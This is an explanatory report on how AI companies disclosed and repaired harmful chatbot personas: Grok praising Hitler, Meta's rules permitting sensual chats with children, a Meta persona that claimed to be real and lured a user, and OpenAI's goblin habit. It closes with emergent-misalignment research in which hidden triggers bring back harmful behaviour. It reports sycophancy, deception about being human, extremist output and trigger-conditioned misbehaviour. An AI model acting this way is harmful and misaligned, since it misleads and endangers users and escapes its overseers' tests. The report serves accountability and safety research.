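Musk's claim is about every set of instructions he tried. If $q$ is the left-wing slant he also objected to and $\varepsilon$ is the most he would tolerate of either, then he found no $c$ that kept both traits low:

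$$\max\{E_p(\theta; c, x),\, E_q(\theta; c, x)\} > \varepsilon \quad \text{for each } c \text{ he tried}$$

xAI's and Musk's explanations can both be true, because xAI explained what set off the episode and Musk explained why the model was so easy to set off. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the highest tolerable score is 0.1, and that the old lines raised extremism from 0.15 to 0.6 while lowering the left-wing slant from 0.3 to 0.1. Deleting the lines removes most of the extremism, as xAI said, but at least one score is above 0.1 with or without them, as Musk said.

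The two statements conflict on whether the problem was fixed. xAI presented the removal of the old code as a way "to prevent further abuse". If Musk was right, another instruction or source of text could have brought out the same character. The phrase "independent of the underlying language model" accurately describes the faulty code, but readers would be wrong to conclude from it that the model was not at fault, since the model wrote every reply and an instruction to sound human and engaging does not normally lead a writer to praise Hitler.

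Giving several other models the three passages and the same posts from X could settle how much Grok's model contributed. If their replies stay decent, Grok's training is part of the cause. xAI published no such test. Musk's remark is not strong evidence either, because it was informal, concerned Grok's politics generally, and promoted his next product.

Within days, xAI reported a related fault in its newer model, Grok 4, which gives Musk's view some support. When asked for its surname, Grok 4, which had none, searched the web and picked up the meme that called it MechaHitler. When asked for its opinion, it sometimes looked up what Musk had said. The text came in through search and had nothing to do with the deleted code. xAI again changed the prompt, telling the model not to trust outside sources about its own identity.

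Willison (2025) could link to the exact lines that xAI had added and see that it later extended one of them. The promise in May made this useful check possible, but the check is only partial because an outsider can't confirm that the published prompt is the complete text the model receives. The July instructions entered through a separate code path, and a published file could easily leave out instructions added that way.

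### Meta changes a rule it calls an error

Meta's failures in 2025 began with decisions that people had approved. On 14 August, Reuters reported on an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards" (carried in Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, 2025). The rules allowed chatbots to hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with children and, in one example, to tell a shirtless eight-year-old that "every inch of you is a masterpiece". They did forbid describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable.

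Meta confirmed that the document was authentic and said it had removed the passages after Reuters asked about them earlier that month. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, called them "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and admitted that the company had enforced its rules inconsistently. Meta had not revised other passages that Reuters had flagged, and it declined to provide the updated document.

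Calling the passages erroneous doesn't explain how they got into the document. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules. This was a worked example with sample wording, which they were less likely to overlook than a typing error. The press had already reported that Meta's chatbots flirted with teenagers. To explain the rule adequately, Meta would have to tell parents who proposed it, what it was meant to achieve and how long it had applied.

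Staff and contractors used the document when they built and trained the chatbots, so even after the company removes a rule, a model trained under it may behave as before until the company retrains the model or blocks the behaviour another way. Stone does not mention retraining in the published answers.

Reuters also reported the death of Thongbue Wongbandue, a retired man from New Jersey with cognitive impairments. The Decoder's *Meta's human-like chatbot personas can mislead users and result in real-world harm* summarises the case. Wongbandue had exchanged romantic messages on Facebook Messenger with "Big sis Billie", a Meta chatbot that insisted it was real and repeatedly invited him to an address. He set out to meet it, fell on the way and died of his injuries three days later.

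MWN Lifestyle, which also relays the Reuters report, dates his journey to 25 March. It traces the persona to "Billie", a character that Meta had promoted in 2023 with the television personality Kendall Jenner. Meta later removed the celebrity-styled characters from people's feeds but left a version of Billie running on Messenger. If that is right, the company had already looked at these characters and could have checked the remaining one's messages to users.

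The messages show what the chatbot wrote, and the fall was the immediate cause of death, but the reporting does not settle how far Meta is responsible. After the incident, the persona's Instagram profile went offline. Neither outlet reports Meta explaining why Billie claimed to be a real person, the behaviour that mattered most in this case. Senator Josh Hawley wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, to demand the company's internal guidelines.

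### Character.AI changes who may talk

Character.AI hosts characters that its users write, so fixing one persona would achieve little. The company first tried restricting younger users, releasing a separate version of its chat for teenagers in 2024, according to Newser's *Chatbot's 'Very, Very Bold' Move* (2025). On 29 October 2025 it announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat by 25 November. Until then they could chat for up to two hours a day, with the limit falling as the date approached.

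Nolan (2025), in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*, connects the ban to legal claims that the company had endangered children. The company instead cited feedback from regulators, safety experts and parents, according to Neowin's *Character.AI to end open-ended chats for under-18s*. Character.AI offered teenagers other features in place of the chats, such as making videos and stories with the characters.

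The ban removed a whole class of conversations, so it didn't depend on finding every harmful character or filtering out every bad reply. It also meant abandoning the teenage version of the chat. But Character.AI cited outside pressure and did not describe what had gone wrong in that version. An explanation would have helped other companies that still rely on a filtered chat for teenagers, and the adults who kept access to the characters.

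The ban's success depends on recognising minors. The company said it would estimate users' ages with its own model, which draws on their interactions and other data, and combine this with outside tools such as the identity-checking service Persona. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported questions about this plan as soon as the company announced it. Journalists can test whether the age limit stops a single account, but only the company can estimate how many minors still get through. Australia's eSafety Commissioner lists the ban as in force from 25 November.

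### The responses side by side

| Case | Time to acknowledge | Layer changed | Cause given | Whom the company told | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, February 2023 | Little over a week after launch, before Roose's column | Length of conversation, then a tone setting | Long chats confuse the model, and it copies the user's tone | Testers, through a public blog | The cap, but not the cause |
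| xAI, May 2025 | The next night | System prompt | Unauthorised edit by an employee | The public, on X | Later prompts, but not the faulty edit |
| xAI, July 2025 | One day for Musk's remark, about three for the full account | Code that supplied instructions | Old instructions that made Grok echo extremist posts | The public, on X | The offending lines, but not the tests |
| Meta, August 2025 | After questions from Reuters | Internal rules | "Erroneous" passages | Reuters | Very little, because Meta withheld the new rules |
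| Character.AI, October 2025 | After about a year of lawsuits | Access by age | Feedback from regulators, experts and parents | The public, by announcement | The age limit, but not how many minors evade it |

The dates are not strictly comparable, since Grok's failures had a clear beginning and the others' did not. Still, the two companies that responded within days faced strange replies that anybody could see and that embarrassed them immediately. At Meta and Character.AI, the harm occurred in private conversations, and the companies made their main changes only after reporters or lawyers collected the evidence.

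The coverage of the five cases does not describe any company directly messaging the people who had received the faulty replies. Microsoft came closest by addressing its blog to the testers, but they would have had to visit the blog to read it.

### What a useful postmortem contains

The best parts of these accounts, along with OpenAI's long postmortem on GPT-4o, suggest that a company should begin by saying when the fault started and ended, which versions and settings had it, and how many people it reached. In May, xAI gave the time almost to the minute, but none of the companies said how many people were exposed. Without that number, outsiders can't tell whether a fault reached a few hundred testers or millions of people.

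The company should then describe the behaviour plainly enough for users to recognise it. Microsoft's phrase about replies outside its "designed tone" would have meant little to someone the chatbot had urged to leave their spouse. With a few real examples, stripped of personal details, that person would know that the fault had affected them and that the chatbot's apparent feelings were part of it.

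A company that names a cause also needs to give evidence for it. If the cause was a system prompt, the company can publish the relevant lines, as xAI did in July. If it was a training fault, the company can describe the reward signal or the data, report what happened when staff removed one element at a time, and say which other explanations remain possible. OpenAI's account of GPT-4o included no such removal test. If the behaviour followed a rule, as at Meta, the company can publish the old and new text and explain the change.

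A good postmortem also covers the warnings the company missed. OpenAI's admission that it had overruled its testers' doubts was probably the most useful part of its post, because other companies can change how they treat such doubts. xAI's July thread starts with the update and doesn't cover what should have stopped it.

Finally, the company should state what it changed, how it tested the change and what might still go wrong. All four companies described their changes, but none published test results from before and after them. Readers therefore can't verify that Bing's longer chats had become safe by March 2023, or that deleting three lines was enough to fix Grok.

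Companies have reasons to withhold details, which can help people bring the behaviour out again. Any admission may also be used in a lawsuit, and an early explanation may be wrong. The risk of misuse seems small for old prompt lines, which a company can publish, and larger for exact instructions for defeating a filter, which it can give to an outside evaluator in confidence. It can also publish a short notice as soon as it confirms the fault and a fuller account after testing, as OpenAI did within a week. The legal risk is harder to remove, and it gives a company the strongest motive to be vague when people have been badly hurt.

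### What companies tell investors

These cases all attracted heavy press coverage, so they are a poor guide to what companies usually disclose. The preprint *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) makes a larger comparison, limited to what companies disclose to investors. Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must tell investors about material risks, meaning those that a reasonable investor would probably consider important, and can face legal liability if they mislead.

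The researchers gathered 9,001 AI incidents from three public databases and 18,229 filings by 328 companies. They used two of Anthropic's Claude models to sort both into the same 24 types of risk, such as toxic content, privacy or false information. On a sample of 100 incidents, the main model agreed closely with a human coder (a Cohen's kappa of 0.92, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect).

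For 1,901 incidents, the company involved had filed reports both before and after. The researchers checked whether it had named that type of risk before the incident, and whether it named the risk or reported the incident afterwards. In 950 cases (50%), the company did neither. It made a disclosure both before and after in 845 cases (44.5%), only afterwards in 99 (5.2%), and only beforehand in 7.

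Companies disclosed the risk type for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security holes, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation. To check whether this gap arose because some companies simply disclose more of everything, the researchers shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents 1,000 times. In the shuffled data, companies had named the risk in advance for 29% of the harms to society, compared with 1% in the real data.

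Persona failures mostly fall between these extremes. Toxic content and unsafe reliance on AI are among the risk types for which companies missed 55% to 64% of incidents. Tesla discloses the risks of drivers relying on its assistance features, but Alphabet, Meta and Snap largely don't disclose the corresponding risks of their chatbots. Disclosure has improved, however. Across five risk types, including these two, the share of incidents missed fell from 76% before 2024 to 30% since.

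An incident can count as disclosed, or "covered", when the company's filings name only the type of risk. In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. That incident counts as covered because filings by Alphabet, Google's parent company, named that type of risk both before and after it. Investors learned from the filings that a chatbot might produce harmful content, but not that one had. Companies left the relevant passage unchanged after 378 of the 845 covered incidents, and after another 368 they made edits that added nothing about the risk. Of all 1,901 incidents, companies themselves reported only 33, or 1.7%.

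That last figure covers only securities filings, so Microsoft's blog posts about Bing or an apology on X would not count. A company that leaves a risk out of its filings has not necessarily broken the law, because an incident that devastates one family may be too small to matter to investors in a company the size of Alphabet. The databases rely on press reports, include allegations, and omit failures that stayed private, for which disclosure by the company would matter most.

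The study covers only companies that file with the SEC, which is its biggest gap for companion AI. This excluded OpenAI, Anthropic and X, although the databases link OpenAI to more incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet. Of the 9,001 incidents, 6,771 involved no SEC-registered company.

For users, the study mainly shows that a duty to inform investors produces little information about particular failures. Allmendinger and colleagues also point out that when companies did act, they did so under pressure from regulators, courts or the press, as Snap did when it added safeguards to its My AI chatbot. Meta and Character.AI also acted under such pressure.

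### Did OpenAI keep its promise about subtle changes?

In a May 2025 post, OpenAI promised to announce even subtle changes to ChatGPT's models and to explain known limitations when it announced incremental updates. The promise to announce changes could do more for users than any filing. OpenAI announced the updates of May and October 2026, but its record over a longer period is more mixed.

OpenAI's earlier disclosure was poor. According to its *Model Release Notes*, in August 2024 it released a version of GPT-4o that users tended to prefer, but admitted that it couldn't specify how the replies differed. It introduced the faulty update of April 2025 as making GPT-4o "more proactive and better at guiding conversations toward productive outcomes", which gave readers no reason to expect flattery. The Decoder reports OpenAI's defence that it lacked methods for tracking subtle improvements and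 that developing a model was an "artisanal, multi-person effort". This is a fair reason for not describing a change completely, but a company could still publish sample replies or the test scores that got worse.

On 6 June 2025, a month after the promise, OpenAI announced that it was rolling back a version of o4-mini, a small reasoning model, because its monitoring tools had detected more flagged content since that version's release. OpenAI had released it less than a week earlier to improve the length of replies. The notes contain no entry for the release, although it was the kind of subtle change that OpenAI had promised to announce. OpenAI may have announced it elsewhere, since the notes also omit the launch of GPT-5.1.

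A clearer lapse came the next year. On 4 February 2026, OpenAI disclosed that on 10 January it had reduced how long GPT-5.2 Thinking worked on an answer at two settings, and had also reduced a third, Extended, by mistake. For more than three weeks, paying users who had chosen Extended got less thinking time than they had selected, without an explanation in the notes. The mistake, which did not involve a harmful persona, shows that the company can change a product without noticing and that a log of intended changes will miss such cases.

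OpenAI has done better at announcing changes in how its models talk. Six entries between October 2025 and May 2026 describe such changes in the "Instant" models, which handle everyday chat. In March 2026, for example, it reduced teasing phrases such as "You'll never believe…". These entries would have been rare before the promise, and users who notice a colder or chattier companion can now use them to find out that the model has changed.

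It has mostly not kept the second half of the promise. None of those six entries lists a known limitation of the new manner. Only two entries in the notes from May 2025 to August 2026 have a section on limitations, both from June 2025. One warns that an update to ChatGPT's voice could cause odd changes of pitch and sounds resembling advertisements, and the other lists features o3-pro did not support. The October 2025 entry on users in distress describes better detection and calmer replies, but not the cases the model still handles badly.

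OpenAI publishes some of this elsewhere. It reported GPT-5.6 Sol's worse result on self-harm in a separate post, and it includes test scores in its system cards. But a user who wants to know why a companion feels different is more likely to look in the release notes, where every change sounds like an improvement. OpenAI acknowledges on a help page that even subtle changes may affect how people experience their conversations.

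Outsiders cannot calculate what share of its changes OpenAI announces, because the notes do not show how many it left out. The o4-mini release and the January mistake appeared in the notes only when OpenAI reversed them. To find unannounced changes that OpenAI kept, an outsider would have to ask ChatGPT the same questions every day and watch for changes in the answers.

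## What separates masking a problem from resolving it?

When xAI deleted three lines of instructions after Grok praised Hitler, it may have removed the cause of the behaviour or only one trigger. Masking a problem means stopping the behaviour from appearing in ordinary use while leaving its cause in place. Resolving it means removing the cause and showing that the behaviour does not return under conditions likely to bring it out. A company can misidentify the cause, so its repair is only plausible until it tests the repaired product.

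A company that only denies a problem, rather than masking or resolving it, disputes the fault or blames the user and changes nothing. One Nomi.AI user described this kind of response from the app's lead developer. A company can also deny a fault to the people who complain while quietly adding a filter against it, or it can mask the fault and say so openly.

OpenAI drew a related distinction in September 2026, when it began publishing reports on misbehaviour in its models. It said it would publish whether or not it had "fully explained or mitigated" the behaviour, as Pearl reported in *‘Be Transparent Only If Asked’* (2026). A company that mitigates a behaviour without being able to explain it has usually masked it. A company can also know exactly why a behaviour happens while users continue to encounter it.

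### What each repair leaves in place

The table lists repairs by how much they change the model, from the least to those that alter its training. The exception is retiring a persona, which comes last because it looks final but may not change the model at all.

| Repair | What it changes | What stays in place | What could bring the behaviour back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting posts | The public record | The whole product | The next similar message |
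| Output filter | Which replies reach the user | A model that still writes the bad replies | Wording the filter misses, or a product without the filter |
| System-prompt line | The instructions before each conversation | The trained habit | A conflicting instruction, or loss of the line |
| Routing to another model | Which model answers the conversations that a detector flags | The faulty model, for all other conversations | A conversation the detector misses |
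| Further fine-tuning | The model's usual behaviour | Much of what it learned earlier | An unusual prompt, or later training that weakens the repair |
| Removing the faulty reward or data | The training of the next model | Every model already in use | A second cause, or old outputs in the new training data |
| Retraining | The model itself | Any faulty reward or data the company failed to find | The same fault in the new training run |
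| Retiring the persona | The choice of characters | Whatever the model learned while training for that character | Another prompt that brings out the same habit |

Filters and system prompts act only while the model is running. *LLM Persona Unlearning* points out that anyone who runs an open-weight model, one whose parameters are free to download, can remove them. Users of a hosted companion app can't, but the company can undo its own fix by accident, as when xAI's July update to Grok restored instructions the company had already dropped.

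A model that behaves well by default after fine-tuning may still be able to play the unwanted character, even though changing the model's parameters looks more like a cure. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports the results of a multiple-choice personality test on a model that had learned an invented word in training. The model scored low on Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy without the word, but near the top of the scale on all three when the word was in the system prompt. Its agreeableness and conscientiousness scores also fell. The model was experimental and the test measured only questionnaire answers, so the result does not show that companion apps contain such triggers, but it does show that a low score under ordinary conditions can't rule one out.

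Removing a faulty reward gets closer to the cause but doesn't help current users, because the reward has already shaped the model's parameters. They have to wait for further training or a new model. Rolling back to an earlier version gives them a better model sooner, but if the company trains again with the same reward, the fault will probably return.

Outsiders also need to know when a repaired model replaced the faulty one. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a case at the Chinese company Xiaomi, whose MiMo-V2.6-Pro model had been repeating the same commands to outside tools. On 25 September 2026 Xiaomi replaced it with a repaired version under the same name, and two days later it published the exact time of the switch. Without that information, someone who tested the model on the 24th and again on the 26th would have thought they were testing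 the same one.

### How ChatGPT learned to talk about goblins

A harmless fault in ChatGPT makes these differences easier to see, because OpenAI published figures for most of the steps. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the company's models increasingly used goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors, starting with GPT-5.1 in November 2025. This counts as a persona failure only because nobody intended it. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT Couldn’t Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) collected phrases that users had reported, such as "sensible little goblin" and "tragic little digital swamp creature".

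OpenAI found the habit while checking GPT-5.1 for verbal tics, after users complained that the model was overfamiliar. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" a few times asked staff to include "goblin" and "gremlin" in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch of GPT-5.1, and "gremlin" by 52%. The increases did not look alarming, and OpenAI does not describe any repair at that stage.

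With GPT-5.4, in March 2026, the creatures became much more common and staff looked again. This time they compared ChatGPT's personalities, the preset styles that users can choose. One of them, Nerdy, had a system prompt that asked for a playful and wise mentor who would "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's replies but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. Per reply, that makes goblins about 78 times as common in Nerdy as elsewhere:

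$$\frac{66.7 / 2.5}{33.3 / 97.5} \approx 78$$

The prompt included an instruction to be playful but did not mention goblins, so staff suspected that the goblins came from training. They used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to compare answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that contained neither word. In 76.2% of the datasets they audited, the reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the answers with those words.

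That still did not explain the third of goblin mentions that came from answers without the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI had applied the reward only to Nerdy answers. But staff found that, over the course of training, creature words increased by nearly the same proportion in answers without the prompt as in answers with it.

OpenAI explains the spread as a feedback loop. In reinforcement learning, the model writes practice answers, which reward signals score. OpenAI rewarded playful answers, some of which happened to mention goblins, so the model began mentioning goblins more often. OpenAI then reused the model's answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate the examples it is given. This training made the model mention goblins even more often in its next answers.

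An example with invented numbers shows how the habit could persist after the persona is retired. Suppose 4% of Nerdy replies and 0.05% of all others mention a goblin. In a sample of 100,000 replies where Nerdy has its actual share, about 100 mentions come from Nerdy and 49 from all other replies, which is close to the split OpenAI found. If training doubles both rates, the counts rise to 200 and 98. If OpenAI then retires Nerdy and its users get ordinary replies, about 100 mentions remain, nearly all in conversations with people who never chose the persona.

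OpenAI has good evidence about the reward, because it compared answers to the same tasks and found a consistent preference, but its evidence for the rest of the loop is less complete. Staff found many examples with goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. OpenAI does not say what share of the data these examples made up, or report training a second model without the reward. It says only that the combined evidence "suggests" that the habit spread from Nerdy.

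### Which of OpenAI's repairs removed the cause?

OpenAI retired the Nerdy persona in mid-March, and the use of creature words in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. This masked the model's habit without fixing it, because it removed the setting that most often brought the habit out but left the model's parameters unchanged. The habit appeared again in GPT-5.5, which used creature words more than GPT-5.4 did even though it never launched with Nerdy.

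OpenAI also removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered training data that contained the words. Both changes act on the cause. But OpenAI gave no count for a model trained after the clean-up, so outsiders can't tell whether the clean-up resolved the problem. Wu and colleagues, who reviewed the evidence up to 1 October 2026, found few comparable measurements of verbal habits in the newest models from any developer.

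The clean-up came too late for GPT-5.5, whose training had begun before staff found the cause. Employees testing the model in Codex immediately noticed that it kept mentioning goblins, and OpenAI added an instruction never to talk about them, or about other animals and creatures, unless they were clearly relevant. This is the simplest form of masking, and OpenAI describes the instruction only as a way to "mitigate" the habit. Its account also includes a command that starts Codex without the instruction, for people who want the model to mention goblins again.

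*Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* reports that Arena, a site where people compare models, ran GPT-5.5 without any such instruction and saw the creature words in its own traffic. This is good evidence that the instruction hid a habit that was still there. It may not have hidden the habit completely, since PC Gamer's *After days of speculation over hard-coded anti-goblin bias from OpenAI* mentions a user's post on X claiming that the goblin talk continued after the update.

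Even without the instruction, the habit did not show up everywhere. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* also reports an informal test in which several GPT models answered simple questions ten times each. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never mentioned goblins when asked what they would like to discuss about fantasy and adventure. The tester took the results as evidence against a fault in training, but OpenAI's account later contradicted that conclusion. Someone who had asked ChatGPT for a wry sense of humour commented that, after they said they liked the goblins, ChatGPT mentioned them in every other turn. A test with a few neutral questions can easily miss a habit that depends on tone.

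OpenAI explained the instruction only after outsiders had found it. The text appeared twice in a file that OpenAI had put on the code-sharing site GitHub when it released the code of the Codex command-line tool (Gizmodo, *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*). A Reddit post drew attention to it that week, according to *OpenAI explains why ChatGPT was obsessed with goblins for a while* (Kerns, 2026). On Tuesday 28 April, Willison (2026) quoted it on his blog and Wired reported on it. OpenAI's explanation is dated Wednesday 29 April. Mother Jones and Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026) give the same date, though Gizmodo puts the explanation on the Monday and PC Gamer on the Thursday.

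OpenAI had little reason to announce a line about goblins, and it published the file itself. But the same sequence would have mattered a great deal if the line had told a companion not to encourage self-harm. Outsiders found the goblin line because they could read Codex's prompt. A similar line could stay in a hidden prompt for years without users learning that the company had seen a reason to add it.

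The goblin habit was also unusually easy to measure, because a computer can count words. Staff still had to read for context, since most uses of "frog" were legitimate. Sycophancy is much harder to measure. Wu and colleagues point out that phrase counts measure surface language, whereas a test for sycophancy has to check what the model endorsed. A company that banned phrases like "What a brilliant idea" and then counted only praise would report success even if the model still approved of bad ideas in plainer language.

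### When masking is the right first step

If people are being harmed now, a company should use whatever stops the behaviour fastest. In April 2025, OpenAI rightly changed ChatGPT's system prompt before it started the rollback, and a new training run would have taken far longer than either. Suppose a persona sends dangerous replies to 100 people a day and a proper repair takes 60 days. A crude filter that stops 80% of those replies would spare 4,800 people in the meantime. The company could not justify withholding the filter just because it leaves the cause in place.

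Sometimes a company also has to act before it knows the cause of a fault. Tracing the fault to the reward, the data or the memory system may take weeks, but the company can block a type of reply in the meantime. Blocking too much for a short time is usually better than letting the companion encourage self-harm.

Masking a problem removes some of the pressure and evidence needed for a lasting repair. Once the bad replies stop reaching users, the complaints and screenshots stop too, and the engineers working on the problem move to other work. To guard against this, a company can save a copy of the faulty version, with its instructions and a sample of its replies, before changing anything. It can also put one person in charge of finding the cause and set a date for a report.

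The goblin case illustrates another risk of leaving the cause in place. Filters and system prompts control what users see, but the practice answers a model writes in training may never pass through them. If the company reuses those answers to train the next model, that model can learn the habit more strongly while users of the current one notice nothing. The habit then reaches users when the company launches a model on which the existing filters and prompts don't work.

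Masking a problem becomes misleading when the company says it has resolved it. A parent who hears that a chatbot is fixed may hand it back to a child. A small company that rents the model for its own companion app may assume that the fault is gone, even though the system prompt it wrote lacks the line that hides the problem. It would then be in the same position as Arena, probably without the traffic analysis that would reveal the fault. The company that masked the problem can honestly say that it has stopped most of the replies, that it doesn't yet know why the model wrote them, and when it expects to know more.

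### A filter that works for years

Suppose a company uses a filter to block its companion's abusive replies, never finds out why the model writes them, and receives no complaints for five years. The company has masked the problem by the definition above. Its users might reasonably ask why they should care, since they have been as safe as they would have been with a model that didn't write abusive replies.

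The difference between filtering a model's harmful output and repairing the model itself matters when something changes. The company may move to a new model that writes abuse in words the filter does not recognise, launch a voice product without the filter, or sell the model to somebody else. Such changes are ordinary, as Replika's changes of model show. A repaired model would still have to pass tests afterwards, but a filtered one depends on every future team remembering why the filter is there.

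A filter can also hide a problem that is getting worse. Suppose the model writes 2,000 abusive replies per million and the filter stops 99% of them, so 20 get through. If an update raises the number of abusive replies to 10,000, then 100 get through. A company that counts only the replies users receive sees an increase of 80 per million, which it may dismiss as noise. If it also counts the replies the filter blocks, it sees them rise from 1,980 to 9,900.

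So a permanent filter can be a responsible choice if the company treats it as a permanent part of the product. The company should count the blocked replies, retest the filter with each new model, and make the product stop answering if the filter fails. It should also test the model without the filter. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant*, a system card for one of its everyday chat models, OpenAI runs its evaluations "without system-level safeguards". Those results measure the model alone, and a second set with the safeguards on would measure what users get. Comparing the two would show a company how much depends on the filter.

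A filter that checks each reply separately works best for behaviour that is recognisable in a single reply, such as slurs or sexual messages to a child. It can't do much about a companion that slowly makes someone dependent on it, because each reply may look harmless on its own. A company can't rely on a filter for that kind of persona, even for a year.

### When is a persona out of reach?

All of this assumes that a company can identify the cause. It may not be able to, because the harmful characters a model learned in pretraining can survive its later training. For most products, it is more useful to look for whatever made the character appear when nobody had asked for it, such as the reward in the goblin case. If the ability to play such a character counted as the cause, no chatbot company could ever do more than mask a persona failure.

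*LLM Persona Unlearning* sets a more demanding goal, which is to make the character unavailable even to people who do ask. The researchers call this persona inaccessibility. A persona $p$ is $\varepsilon$-inaccessible in a model with parameters $\theta$ if

$$E_p(\theta; c, x) \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } c \in \mathcal{C}(p) \text{ and every } x \in \mathcal{X}(p)$$

As in the first section, $E_p$ is the persona's average score under system prompt $c$ and user message $x$, here on a scale from 0 to 1. The set $\mathcal{C}(p)$ contains every system prompt that describes the persona and asks the model to adopt it, and $\mathcal{X}(p)$ contains every user message that gives the persona a chance to show. The tolerance $\varepsilon$ is the highest average score at which the persona still counts as absent, with $0 \le \varepsilon < 1$.

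For a sycophantic persona, $c$ might be an instruction to agree with the user unconditionally, and $x$ might be a question about whether remote work is always better than working on site. If the persona were inaccessible, the model would give a balanced answer despite the instruction. It may still be able to describe sycophancy accurately, but it would no longer behave that way on request.

The word "every" makes the standard very strict. No one can try every prompt, and the paper's main test uses 250 combinations per persona, made from 50 questions and five instructions. The strictness suits an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads it can write any system prompt. On an ordinary companion app, the company writes the system prompt and can avoid asking for a cruel character. Some users also have good reasons to ask for one. A novelist may want dialogue for a villain, and someone who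 has left a controlling partner may want to practise saying no. If the company made the persona inaccessible, these users would lose that option, even though the failure it wanted to prevent never depended on such requests.

A product with a fixed prompt needs the average to stay low under the conditions it actually creates. Call the set of those conditions $\mathcal{D}$. It includes the company's own instructions, the memories it adds and, on a platform such as Character.AI, the descriptions that users write for their characters. The requirement is then

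$$E_p(\theta; c, x) \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } c \in \mathcal{D} \text{ and every } x \in \mathcal{X}(p)$$

On a platform where users write the characters, $\mathcal{D}$ may contain many requests for harmful personas, so the two standards differ less. Both standards need a carefully chosen $\varepsilon$, because the average can be low even when a few replies are extreme. If one reply in 100 scores 1 and the rest score 0, the average is only 0.01, but a million such replies would include 10,000 with the worst score.

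The stricter standard also misses many failures because $\mathcal{C}(p)$ contains only explicit requests for the persona, and these failures begin with a prompt for something else. Nerdy's instructions were to use playful language, and Grok's were to sound human and keep things engaging. A company could therefore test every explicit request for a goblin-loving or extremist character and never try the prompt that caused the failure.

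## How can anyone check that a harmful persona is gone?

A test finds a persona failure only if it includes a prompt similar to the one that triggers the failure, and a company may not know that prompt. The best evidence on how far to trust such tests comes from experiments in which researchers damage a model on purpose, repair it, and check whether any damage remains.

Many of these build on the insecure-code experiment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour made it behave badly in general. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment. It is a useful stand-in for a persona failure because the researchers know what caused it.

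### The "toxic persona" inside GPT-4o

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI produced the effect by training GPT-4o on insecure code or on wrong advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. When they asked a model trained on wrong car advice for quick ways to make money, its first suggestion was to rob a bank.

To see what had changed inside the model, they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activations into features, some of which people can interpret. They compared the activity of 2.1 million features before and after the bad training and picked the thousand whose activity had risen most. Then they turned each one up or down while the model was writing. The feature with the strongest effect on harmful answers is most active in ordinary documents on quotations from morally questionable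 characters, so they named it the "toxic persona". Turning it up made the normal GPT-4o give malicious answers, and turning it down made the damaged models behave better.

The feature also gave an earlier warning than the models' answers did. When only 5% of the training examples were bad, the feature was already more active, but the test of the answers still showed 0% misalignment. Harmful answers appeared only once bad examples made up 25% of the health data or 75% of the code. A company that monitored such features might therefore catch a fault before it reached users. But Wang and colleagues already knew which behaviour they were looking for, and they compared models from just before and just after a short training run. They acknowledge that finding an unknown fault after much longer training would be harder.

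The repair looked easy. Training the model on about 120 examples of secure code lowered its misalignment score to 0.1%, which reflected a single ambiguous answer. (The number of examples is 200 in a table in the same paper and a few hundred in the abstract.) Training it instead on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, lowered the score to 0.5%.

In a broader set of tests, some behaviours had not fully returned to normal after 180 training steps. The model repaired with health advice was also more likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with secure code. The health advice had stopped most of the broader harmful behaviour, but it came closer to masking the original fault than to resolving it. Wang and colleagues say their result covers only this type of misalignment.

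Harmless training data can make a fault worse. An internal OpenAI version of GPT-4o, which lacked the usual training to refuse harmful requests, sometimes recommended suicide to users who had not raised the subject. It did so more often after the researchers fine-tuned it on benign text written by humans.

### Clean answers to the standard questions

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, tried the same kind of repair on a larger scale and changed the test. They trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. They asked three separately trained copies eight standard questions, such as "How do I make a quick buck?", 100 times each. Then they repeated the questions with a system prompt that told the model to fill in a template and format its answer as a Python string. The prompt is harmless but resembles the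 coding tasks in the insecure-code training data.

After the full 10,000 examples, the models gave almost no misaligned answers to the plain questions (the paper variously reports 0%, near zero and 0.1%). With the coding template the rate was 0.41%, while GPT-4o without the bad training gave no misaligned answers. Dubiński and colleagues call this conditional misalignment, because the harmful behaviour is absent on standard tests but appears when a prompt resembles the data that caused it.

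A rate of 0.41% is only about 10 answers out of 2,400, so the tenfold difference is approximate. The bad answers were also concentrated in two of the eight questions. Still, the researchers found similar results with a different set of benign examples and with DeepSeek-V3.1, a model from another company, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

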